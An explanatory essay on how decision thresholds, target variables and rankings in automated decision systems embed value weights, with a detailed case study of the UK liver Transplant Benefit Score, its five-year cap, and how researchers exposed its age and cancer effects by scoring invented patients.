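# Auditing automated decision systems for hidden value weights

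## How a rule that maximises expected outcomes comes to contain value weights

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a person or a case to take an action, or to recommend one that an official, doctor or manager then follows or overrides. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, governments to choose households for cash support, and social media companies to order the posts in a feed. In most of these systems, a statistical model fitted to past cases makes a prediction, such as the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The quantity the model predicts, in this case default, is its target variable. The decision threshold is the level of the prediction at which the system acts. The action is what then happens to the person, such as the bank refusing the loan or passing the application to a human reviewer.

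A system of this kind also contains value weights. A value weight is the relative importance that a decision rule gives to one outcome, error or person over another, whether or not anyone chose it. Designers sometimes write the weights down. Often, though, the weights follow from choices that looked purely technical, and an auditor has to infer them from what the system does or how its designers built it.

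Value weights are unavoidable because of how such a system picks its action. The textbook method is to maximise the expected outcome, which means scoring how good or bad each possible result of an action would be, multiplying each score by the probability of that result, adding up the products, and taking the action with the highest total. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates the method with a skater looking at a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, trying the ice scores 4 − 1 = 3, staying ashore scores 0, and the skater should go. If the soaking is instead five times as bad as the skating is good, trying the ice scores 4 − 5 = −1 and the skater should stay ashore, even though the ice and the evidence are the same.

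### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Take a clinic that must decide whether to send a patient for a further test. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The clinic can make two errors. A false alarm (testing a healthy patient) costs c_FP, and a missed case (sending a sick patient home) costs c_FN. For the moment, correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

- the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP, since acting goes wrong only if the patient is healthy;
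- the expected cost of not acting is p × c_FN, since doing nothing goes wrong only if the patient is sick.

Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold rule:

**act when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**

The rule can also be used in reverse to work out the cost ratio from the threshold, and most audits of thresholds depend on this. If a system acts at threshold t, the cost ratio c_FN / c_FP must equal (1 − t) / t. This ratio is the number of false alarms that the rule treats as being as bad as one missed case. At a threshold of 5%, it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. For example, testing 100 patients who each have a 5% risk produces 95 false alarms and finds 5 cases. If a clinic considers this only just worth doing, it accepts 19 false alarms for each case it finds.

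| Threshold at which the system acts | False alarms treated as equal to one missed case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

Correct decisions are seldom free in practice. The computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule, which also has costs for a case correctly found (c_TP) and a healthy person correctly left alone (c_TN):

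t = (c_FP − c_TN) / (c_FP + c_FN − c_TP − c_TN)

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scores each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding a cancer therefore reduces that percentage by 95 − 15 = 80 points, while needless surgery raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At this threshold, the model flags 98% of the cancers and correctly clears 61% of the benign tumours. A threshold of 31% produces the fewest errors in the paper's data, but the model then flags only 88% of the cancers and clears 85% of the benign tumours.

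Elkan also noticed that the four costs affect the decision only through the single number that fixes t. This simplifies the designer's task but limits what an auditor can learn. An auditor who knows the threshold exactly knows only one ratio, which infinitely many cost tables share.

Even that ratio is trustworthy only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies (of the patients who get a 5% prediction, about 5 in 100 turn out to be sick). *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, an example in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how far off the ratio can be. It uses 1,000 German credit records and sets the cost of approving a bad borrower at five times the cost of refusing a good one. The formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. (A comment in the example's code gives 1/5, which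 is the cost ratio, not the threshold.) The library's tuning tool, which searched for the lowest-cost cut-off by testing on held-out portions of the data, returned 2%. An auditor who put 2% through the formula would conclude that the lender treats a bad loan as 49 times worse than a lost customer, when the developers had set the ratio at 5. A second run, without the held-out tests, gave 28%, or a ratio of about 2.6.

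If a developer doesn't choose a threshold, the library uses its default of 50%, which gives the two kinds of error equal weight. The library's manual describes this default as "most likely not optimal". Researchers apply the same equal weighting when they judge models by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking models by accuracy is mathematically the same as ranking them by expected harm from errors, with both kinds weighted equally. In criminal sentencing, that would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness and accountability.

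### When there is not enough for everyone

The threshold rule suits decisions that a system can take one at a time. Many public programmes instead have a fixed number of places, so the cut-off falls where the places run out. A care programme with 100 places and 1,000 candidates takes the top tenth, however serious its managers consider a missed case. Because the budget sets the cut-off, the programme's value weights are in how it ranks the candidates.

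For these cases the rule needs two quantities for each person. One is the expected benefit, b, which is an estimate of the treatment effect: the difference the decision makes to the person's outcome, compared with not taking it. The other is the welfare weight, w, a value weight on people: how much a unit of benefit to this person counts against the same benefit to someone else. If every place costs the same, the best use of the places is:

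**help person i when w_i × b_i exceeds a cutoff**

with the cutoff at the level that just uses up the places. The proof is a swap. If someone outside the programme had a higher product than someone inside, exchanging the two would raise the total, so the best allocation must fill the places from the top. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, use a rule of this form to study an anti-poverty programme. In their version b is itself a weighted sum, with a weight for each kind of outcome (health, schooling, consumption) and a constant for the value of receiving the programme at all.

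Many systems rank people by risk and ignore how much they would benefit from help. Ranking by benefit would give the same order only if the people at highest risk also stood to gain the most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) treats this as a hypothesis to test, and estimates the treatment effect separately at each level of the risk score. There is no general reason for the hypothesis to hold, since a patient beyond help is at very high risk but has nothing to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on a Kenyan cash transfer in which the households that gained most were not always the poorest. An agency that ranks by risk in such a setting either gives extra welfare weight to people at high risk or is mistaken about who benefits, and its list of recipients would look the same in both cases.

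### Where the weights enter

Value weights enter most obviously through the penalties assigned to errors and the weights placed on people. The choice of target variable is less obvious but often matters more, because any outcome missing from the target has a weight of zero unless a later step restores it. Designers often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as when a hospital programme predicts medical spending instead of illness. Anything else that affects the proxy then affects the decision too. The time horizon can also exclude outcomes. A transplant score that counts survival over five years gives no weight to survival after that.

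Weights on people can be explicit. Under President Biden, the US government revised Circular A-4, its guide to weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, to allow distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The Trump administration rescinded the revisions in 2025 (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025). An analysis without distributional weights still has weights, because it counts every dollar the same, whoever receives it.

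The last place value weights can enter is the formula that combines the numbers. Economists call a formula that turns many people's gains into one total a social welfare function, and Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose that designers of AI systems choose one openly. Suppose one plan gives two people gains of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Without any explicit weights, adding up the gains favours the first plan, 11 to 10, while counting only the worst-off person's gain favours the second, 5 to 1.

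Even the scale used to measure an outcome can introduce value weights. Björkegren and colleagues enter household consumption as a logarithm, so a 10% rise counts equally for every household. An extra peso for a household living on 100 pesos therefore counts about ten times as much as one for a household living on 1,000, even before anyone assigns a welfare weight. They warn that if an analyst wrongly assumes that value rises linearly with consumption, the curvature may show up in the estimated welfare weights.

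The value judgement is in the rule that turns a prediction into a place on a priority list, not in the predictive model's coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies each input. A large coefficient on age in a model of mortality means that older patients die more often, other inputs being equal, and implies nothing about how much their deaths matter. The same coefficient would move older patients up the list in a hospital that prioritises those most likely to die, and down the list in one that prioritises those most likely to survive. Coefficients in a formula that sets priority directly are closer to value weights, but they also reflect other things, such as how much each person would benefit. Mexico's PROGRESA programme ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones, but Björkegren and colleagues estimate that it gave them a slightly lower welfare weight, because those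 households gained so much more from the money.

### Can the model builder stay out of it?

A natural response is to have technical staff supply the probabilities and someone with the proper authority supply the values. Philosophers of science argued over this division in the 1950s, and their arguments apply to software with little change.

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the division fails. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required must "depend on how serious a mistake would be". People rightly demand a much higher probability before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.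 He made the same point about statistical tests, where the researcher must choose in advance how often to risk a false positive. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term that *Inductive Risk and Values* traces to Carl Hempel in 1965.

Jeffrey replied three years later that Rudner's first step is wrong. Suppose a physician is deciding whether to give a child polio vaccine from a particular batch, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is free of active virus might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. Accepting the hypothesis that it is virus-free would therefore serve the physician badly, while rejecting it would serve the veterinarian badly. Using the stricter standard for everybody would be wrong for every user with less at stake. Jeffrey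 concluded that the scientist should report the probability without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis, and let each user judge how serious each possible error would be.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that stating that the probability is p already means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, so the question of how sure to be arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. But he listed Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it, but insisted that they would still not save Rudner's view.

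Much of this disagreement disappears when the system is automated. Jeffrey and Rudner agree that acting requires a judgement about how bad the possible errors would be, but disagree about who should make it. In Jeffrey's account, a physician receives the probability and decides whether to inject. A fully automated system has nobody in that role, so somebody must have built the judgement into the software beforehand. Jeffrey also assumes that the hypothesis is already given, whereas a model builder has usually helped decide what to predict and over what period. His division of labour can therefore relieve the model builder of setting the threshold, but not of choosing the target variable.

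Within those limits his advice has become sound engineering practice. Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards, in a separate and explicit step. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a theoretical case for the same policy and describes what happens otherwise. Developers often build the cost ratio into training, by penalising the model more heavily for missed cases than for false alarms. If the penalties are w₁ and w₀ and the true probability is q, the output that minimises the penalty is

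w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty of 19 for missed cases and 1 for false alarms, and leaves the decision threshold at its default of 50%. A person with a true risk of 5% then gets a score of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 50%, and a person with a true risk of 20% gets about 83%. The system therefore acts at a true risk of 5%, which treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. From outside, it appears to weight both errors equally and to overestimate people's risk. By a theorem of Elkan's, deleting 18 of every 19 healthy cases from the training data has the same effect in theory.

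Gans's main objection to weighted training is that it can lose information. Standard safeguards against overfitting pull a model's scores towards the middle. If high-risk and low-risk people end up with the same scores as a result, no threshold chosen later can separate them. His proof has conditions, and he says that developers must check one of them whenever a penalty exceeds 1, as the 19 above does. He also accepts that building the penalties into training can be the better choice when the people using the probabilities would struggle to apply the right threshold.

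### Beliefs and values come out mixed

Gans's formula illustrates the main difficulty in auditing for value weights. A decision depends on beliefs (how likely each outcome is, who would benefit) and on values (how much each outcome or person matters). An observer sees only the decision, and different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same decision.

Suppose an agency has one place and two applicants, Ana and Ben, and it picks Ana. Under the scarce-goods rule, this choice implies that Ana's weight times her expected benefit exceeds Ben's weight times his.

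| Expected benefit to Ana | Expected benefit to Ben | Weight on Ana, relative to Ben, that makes Ana the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | more than 2 |
| 4 | 4 | more than 1 |
| 8 | 4 | more than 0.5 |

An observer who thinks Ana gains half as much as Ben must conclude that the agency favours her by more than two to one. An observer who thinks she gains twice as much can conclude only that the agency may favour her, weigh the two equally, or favour Ben by less than two to one. More decisions about more applicants would narrow these ranges, but the inferred weights would still depend on the observer's estimates of the gains. Doubling every estimate of what people like Ana gain and halving the weight on them leaves every product in the rule, and therefore every decision, unchanged.

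Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about a policy that puts poor households first. It could reflect a higher welfare weight on the poor, equal weights and larger benefits to the poor, or even a higher weight on the rich, if the poor benefit by a wide enough margin. Their later summary of the work, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), notes that a policy that looks neutral between groups can hide a strong preference if one group gains much less from the same help.

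Medical thresholds have the same problem, though it is easier to overlook there. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts a patient's risk by a tenth, it breaks even at a risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, it breaks even at 5%. So if two doctors have the same values, but one thinks the drug cuts risk by a fifth and the other by a tenth, they will use thresholds of 5% and 10%. An auditor who relied only on the formula would report cost ratios of 19 and 9 and wrongly conclude that the doctors have different values, when they only disagree about how well the drug works.

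The usual way to separate value weights from benefits is to establish one of them independently. Economists use "revealed preference" to mean the value weights that would make a set of observed choices the best ones, given stated assumptions. Those assumptions must include what the choices would achieve. A randomised trial can supply this information by measuring who benefits, and whatever the benefits don't explain in the ranking can then be attributed to the weights.

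A trial measures actual benefits, though, and the people who designed the rule may have expected different ones. Björkegren and colleagues therefore distinguish the values a policy implies from the values its makers hold. If officials thought indigenous households would gain little and gave them priority anyway, they may have meant to favour them, even though the policy's implied weight on those households is low. The implied weight is still useful because officials who see it can correct the policy. The analyst must also decide which characteristics the weights may depend on. If a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves race out, the bias can look like a preference about income.

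### Unintended, undocumented and concealed weights

A value weight can be hidden for different reasons. It is unintended if nobody meant to set it: a developer might leave the threshold at 50% without realising that this treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Rudner suspected that this happens even when the stakes are enormous. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the question in that form. A weight is undocumented if no record states it or gives the reasons for it. Wynants and colleagues complain that researchers often publish clinical thresholds chosen ad hoc, leaving unstated their assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, which may make no clinical sense. A weight is concealed if people who know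 it keep it from those with a reason to ask, as when a company withholds what its ranking formula rewards.

The categories overlap, because an unintended weight is nearly always undocumented too. The remedy depends on the category and may be to tell the developer, demand a written justification or compel disclosure. An auditor can recover a weight by testing the system's behaviour, but needs design records or testimony to tell which category it belongs to.

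An auditor's access therefore limits what they can establish. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the model, its data or its documents. With inside access, the auditor also sees model weights, training data or design documents. (Model weights are the fitted numbers inside a model, and like the coefficients above they are not value weights.) *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides inside access into "white-box" access to the model's workings and "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields direct evidence about how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access could be necessary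 for every audit and still be insufficient for a rigorous one.

The system with the hidden penalty of 19 shows how an auditor's access affects what they can find. With black-box access, an auditor could vary the inputs and find that the action changes at a score of 50%, but the outputs alone would not reveal that this score stands for a true risk of 5%. An auditor with inside access could read the penalty in the training code. An auditor with neither the code nor the model could still detect it from outcome data, by following up people who scored 50% and counting how many turned out to be cases. The benefits in the scarce-goods rule are harder to determine, because they depend on what would have happened to the same people under the other decision. No file in the system contains that information, so an auditor has to estimate the benefits from a trial or something close to one.

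## The UK liver allocation score: testing a formula with invented patients

The UK has fewer donor livers than patients who need one. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation and allocation, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list in its 2024/25 report. Since March 2018 it has ranked most adults on that list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. The score is an estimated treatment effect, and ranking by it applies the scarce-goods rule with no explicit welfare weights. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

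The earlier system sent each liver to a transplant centre according to the region it came from, and doctors there chose a patient mainly by need. A working group began looking for a replacement in 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), it was asked to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers. The designers simulated who would have received livers under three rankings, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024): by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They judged that ranking by the difference did best on deaths and years of life.

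### How the score works

Each time a liver becomes available, a computer runs two statistical models for every patient of compatible blood group and weight. One predicts survival on the waiting list without a transplant. The other predicts survival after a transplant with this particular liver. Each model gives a curve showing the probability that the patient is still alive at each later date, and the area under the curve up to year five is the time the patient can expect to live within those five years. The score is the difference between the two areas, in days:

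**score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant**

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Five years is 1,826 days, so nobody can score more than that.

The original score used 28 variables, 21 describing the patient and 7 the donor. According to a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, the first waiting-list model was based on 4,827 registrations between 2006 and 2012, and the first post-transplant model on 3,484 transplants in the same years. The waiting-list model starts from a baseline risk of death and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic, such as age or a blood test result. Both models have separate versions for patients with liver cancer.

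The score doesn't decide who gets every liver. Patients who need a transplant most urgently come first, and children have separate arrangements. The liver from one donor in ten goes to a list of patients with complications such as intractable itching, in order of waiting time. Livers donated after the heart has stopped, rather than after brain death, go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients.

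### What the five-year cap leaves out

The formula counts only days of life before the fifth anniversary, giving each full weight. The developers said they chose this cap because five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote that explanation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* and treat the cap as a wrong target variable, a fault that also appeared in a US hospital programme.

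The effect is easiest to see with two patients. Both are invented, and so are all their numbers.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive in the next five, with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, without one | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| **Score** | **2.0 years (730 days)** | **3.4 years (1,241 days)** |
| Expected remaining lifetime, with a transplant | 30 years | 14 years |
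| Expected remaining lifetime, without one | 3 years | 1 year |
| **Lifetime gain** | **27 years** | **13 years** |

The 62-year-old ranks first, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years. The score counts 3.4 of the older patient's 13 extra years and only 2 of the younger patient's 27. Better surgery would hardly help the 30-year-old's ranking, because someone who can expect to live 2.4 of the next five years without a transplant can't score more than 2.6, however long the new liver lasts.

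Let v be the value of a year after the five-year cap, relative to a year before it. The younger patient's total is then 2 + 25v and the older patient's is 3.4 + 9.6v, so the younger patient comes first once v exceeds 1.4 / 15.4, or about 0.09. Ranking the older patient first is therefore right only if a year of life after the fifth is worth less than about a tenth of a year before it. An auditor who assumed that the designers cared about whole lifetimes would instead conclude from the same ranking that they valued a year for the older patient at least 27 / 13, or about 2.1, times as much as a year for the younger one.

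There is no sign that the designers held either view. They recorded the cap as a decision about data, which makes its effect on priorities an unintended value weight. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper by Allen and colleagues lists the cap among the scheme's limitations but doesn't mention that the cap moves younger patients down the list.

### How the age effect came to light

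A patient group had pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In feedback through official channels, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, it wrote that "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also complained that the proposed model ignored the extra years younger patients lose when they die, and the damage that long waits do to careers and family life.

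The scheme went ahead with the cap. Before it began, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 younger patients were waiting 156 days longer, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list, so finding out whether the formula was responsible required testing the formula itself.

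One of the people who did so was Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who needed a liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis and had been on the list since July 2021. The *Financial Times* told her story in November 2023, in an investigation that Narayanan and colleagues summarise. She found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal.

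Meredith then found a public web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. It takes a patient's details and returns the score, so anyone with a browser has black-box access to the formula. She used it to see how much her age counted against her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

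### The cancer patients who seemed to live longer

Harrison also tested the formula's output more formally, with Attia and Rowe. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a short article in *The Lancet*, reported a result that makes no medical sense. As Narayanan and colleagues describe it, the waiting-list model predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients.

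The error probably comes from fitting separate models to very different groups. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Tables published by NHS Blood and Transplant show that they were older (a median of 58, against 53) but that their livers worked much better. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre, against 57 in the other group. A model fitted to these patients would mostly reflect how people with cancer and fairly good livers fare. But comparing two patients who are identical except for cancer requires predictions for people with cancer and much worse livers, and the data included few of them.

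It was also based on only 660 cancer patients in total, hardly any of whom were still waiting after two years, so there was little evidence for the curve between years two and five. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes using a single benefit model for both groups instead.

### Testing the effect of age

The same team published a larger study in 2024, this time on age. They started with 2,093 real patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers combined their ages and blood results with representative synthetic data, ran the resulting cases through the formula and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups were equally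 ill as measured by UKELD, the UK's standard severity score based on a few blood tests, with a median of 56 in both.

| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant (within five years) | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant (within five years) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients scored nearly twice as high, and almost all of the difference comes from the first row. The two groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant but by only 26 days with one. This fits Narayanan and colleagues' observation that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the cap gives nearly everyone a similar figure for survival with a new liver. As a result, the scheme came close to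 ranking patients by need, although it was designed to weigh benefit as well.

The team also estimated how ill a patient had to be before a liver offer became likely. Some older patients reached that point with a severity score below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a score above 60. The corresponding severity scores in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, didn't favour either age group.

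These figures reflect both a value, the zero weight on years after the fifth, and a belief, that among equally ill patients the older ones would die more than three times as fast without a transplant. Correcting one would leave the other in place. Some difference is plausible, but the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the estimate. The sickest patients tended to get transplants first and then dropped out of the data, which makes the waiting list look safer than it is. The designers of the first version corrected for this by giving extra statistical weight to some of the patients who remained. The analyses used to choose the factors for the 2022 version omitted that correction.

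It is also unclear how much more younger patients would gain over a lifetime. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with those who did not, over a period longer than five years. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or more. The study's measure also stops at a fixed horizon, which would leave out the most benefit for the youngest patients, and the patients without transplants may have differed in other ways. But if these figures are roughly right, removing the cap would bring patients in their thirties and forties level with those in their fifties and sixties, not far ahead of them as the invented example might suggest.

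### Why invented patients worked

NHS Blood and Transplant had published the list of variables, and the 2021 methods paper gave the coefficients, but neither was enough to reveal the problems. The list includes age but doesn't show whether age raises or lowers the score. It omits the five-year cap, because the cap is part of the target variable. Yet public communications about the scheme focused on the inputs, as Narayanan and colleagues note.

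The coefficients were no easier to interpret. Some characteristics also appear in interactions, terms that let the effect of one characteristic depend on another, and the methods paper warns against reading the coefficient for such a characteristic by itself. In the original waiting-list model for patients without cancer, for example, the hazard ratio for age was 0.85. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the risk of death, so 0.85 by itself would suggest that older patients were less likely to die waiting and therefore had lower scores than younger patients, the opposite of the pattern that people complained about. The cancer error was even harder to spot on paper, since it appears only when someone puts the same patient through two separate models and compares the results.

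An auditor can measure how the formula responds to a field by filling in every field for a simulated patient, calculating the score, then changing only that field and recalculating. The difference between the two scores already includes the effects of the interactions, both survival models and the cap. Comparing real patients seldom isolates one field, because a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old on the list usually differ in diagnosis and blood results as well as age. The technique works on any system that accepts made-up cases, including language models asked to allocate organs.

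The cancer result illustrates a weakness of testing with invented patients. An invented patient may combine characteristics that hardly ever occur together, and a formula that fails on such a patient might still work for the people on the list. The Edinburgh study started from real blood results for this reason. Allocation records also help, and they showed that cancer patients were in fact getting few livers. Simulation also cannot show whether a prediction is true. It established that the formula predicts older patients will die sooner, but only follow-up data could show whether they do.

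### The defence and the 2022 revision

The main argument for the score is that fewer people died waiting. Using registry data from before and after the change, Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years (p < 0.0001) and that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005). Survival after transplantation did not get worse. The Edinburgh researchers, though critical of the score, note that death rates became more equal across age groups. If the aim is for everyone on the list to face a similar risk of dying, giving priority to older patients may be the way to achieve it. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme to BBC News, saying it must prevent deaths on the list by helping those most in need.

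A before-and-after comparison can't separate the score's effect from that of the other changes made in 2018. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from better measurement of need, or from the national list, which sent livers to very sick patients in regions that had previously had too few. Later figures are less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* of October 2025, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%. The scheme has therefore done better than the old system in some years but not all, and the period included the pandemic.

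Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet* after the cancer finding. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they replied that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer comes back. Both points could justify a low score for some cancer patients, and the bilirubin figures support the first. But neither explains why cancer should lengthen a patient's predicted life when the blood results are the same. If recurrence is the reason for caution, it belongs in the model of survival after a transplant. The reader adds that MELD, a severity score the critics prefer, also has problems with cancer patients.

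NHS Blood and Transplant had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients before the article appeared. Its monitoring committee raised the problem, and in November 2019 its liver advisers agreed to set up a working group. The group updated the data to 2016 and ran 14 simulations of a year's allocation. Real data for the waiting-list curve ran out after about two years, so the group used an estimate based on other registries and clinical knowledge. The revised score took effect in October 2022.

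One of the main outcomes the group compared across its simulations was how often a cancer patient came top of the list. Choosing between survival curves is nominally a factual question about how long people live, but people who can see how many livers would go to cancer patients under each curve are also deciding what share those patients should get. This may well be a sensible way to correct a faulty model, but it introduces a value weight, and anyone who saw only the final curve would take it for a medical estimate.

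### Does predicting benefit commit a health service to utilitarianism?

Narayanan and colleagues argue that ranking patients by predicted benefit commits a health service to a utilitarian view, on which the right allocation is the one that does the most good in total. Other moral considerations tend to be left out because they are hard to express as numbers. Many people feel, for example, that patients born with liver disease have a stronger claim than patients who drank heavily, but no committee would want to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking. Some donors might prefer to help people in their own region, which a national ranking ignores. Narayanan and colleagues object to a health service adopting utilitarian allocation for ease of calculation and without a democratic decision, but not to utilitarian allocation itself.

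The ethics paper *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* offers some support for the idea that better calculation changes policy. Most countries have ranked liver patients by urgency, partly because survival after treatment was too hard to predict. Better algorithms make it more practical to consider outcomes.

The working group chose the scheme's overall aim deliberately, so "unnoticed" is too strong a word for it. The group had explicit instructions to reduce deaths and lengthen survival, and it compared benefit with the alternatives before choosing it. The scheme also departs from simple maximising in several places, such as reserving one donor in ten for patients ranked by waiting time. A mismatch between the stated aim and the formula did escape scrutiny. The designers said they were maximising years of life, but their formula counted only years of life within five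 years, and a utilitarian would have as much reason to object to that as anyone else.

Most of the possible remedies would bring in other value weights. A longer horizon would favour people with more years ahead of them. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, asks the scheme to count quality of life, and quotes patients who describe their years on the list as merely existing. Counting present suffering as a reason for priority would help them. But Narayanan and colleagues point out that the usual method in health economics, which counts a year of life for less if the person is in poor health, can put disabled people at a disadvantage.

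### Where the scheme stands in 2026

The 2022 revision kept both the five-year cap and the use of age. The allocation policy in force since October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. The policy lists 16 patient variables and 6 donor variables for the score, fewer than the original, and age is still among them. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant set the coefficient for one of the 16, whether the patient is in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer, so it no longer affects their scores. The listed changes in the October 2025 version concern how many livers a centre may accept at once and which livers surgeons should split between two patients.

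The age pattern also appears in the latest monitoring, though less clearly. The median age of adults joining the list for a non-emergency transplant has stayed between 54 and 56 since 2018, close to the earlier figure of 55. Yet NHS Blood and Transplant found that the age mix of people who received livers from brain-dead donors, the kind the score allocates, varied significantly between periods (p = 0.00066). The test doesn't show which age groups received a larger share, and it includes some livers that went to patients outside the score.

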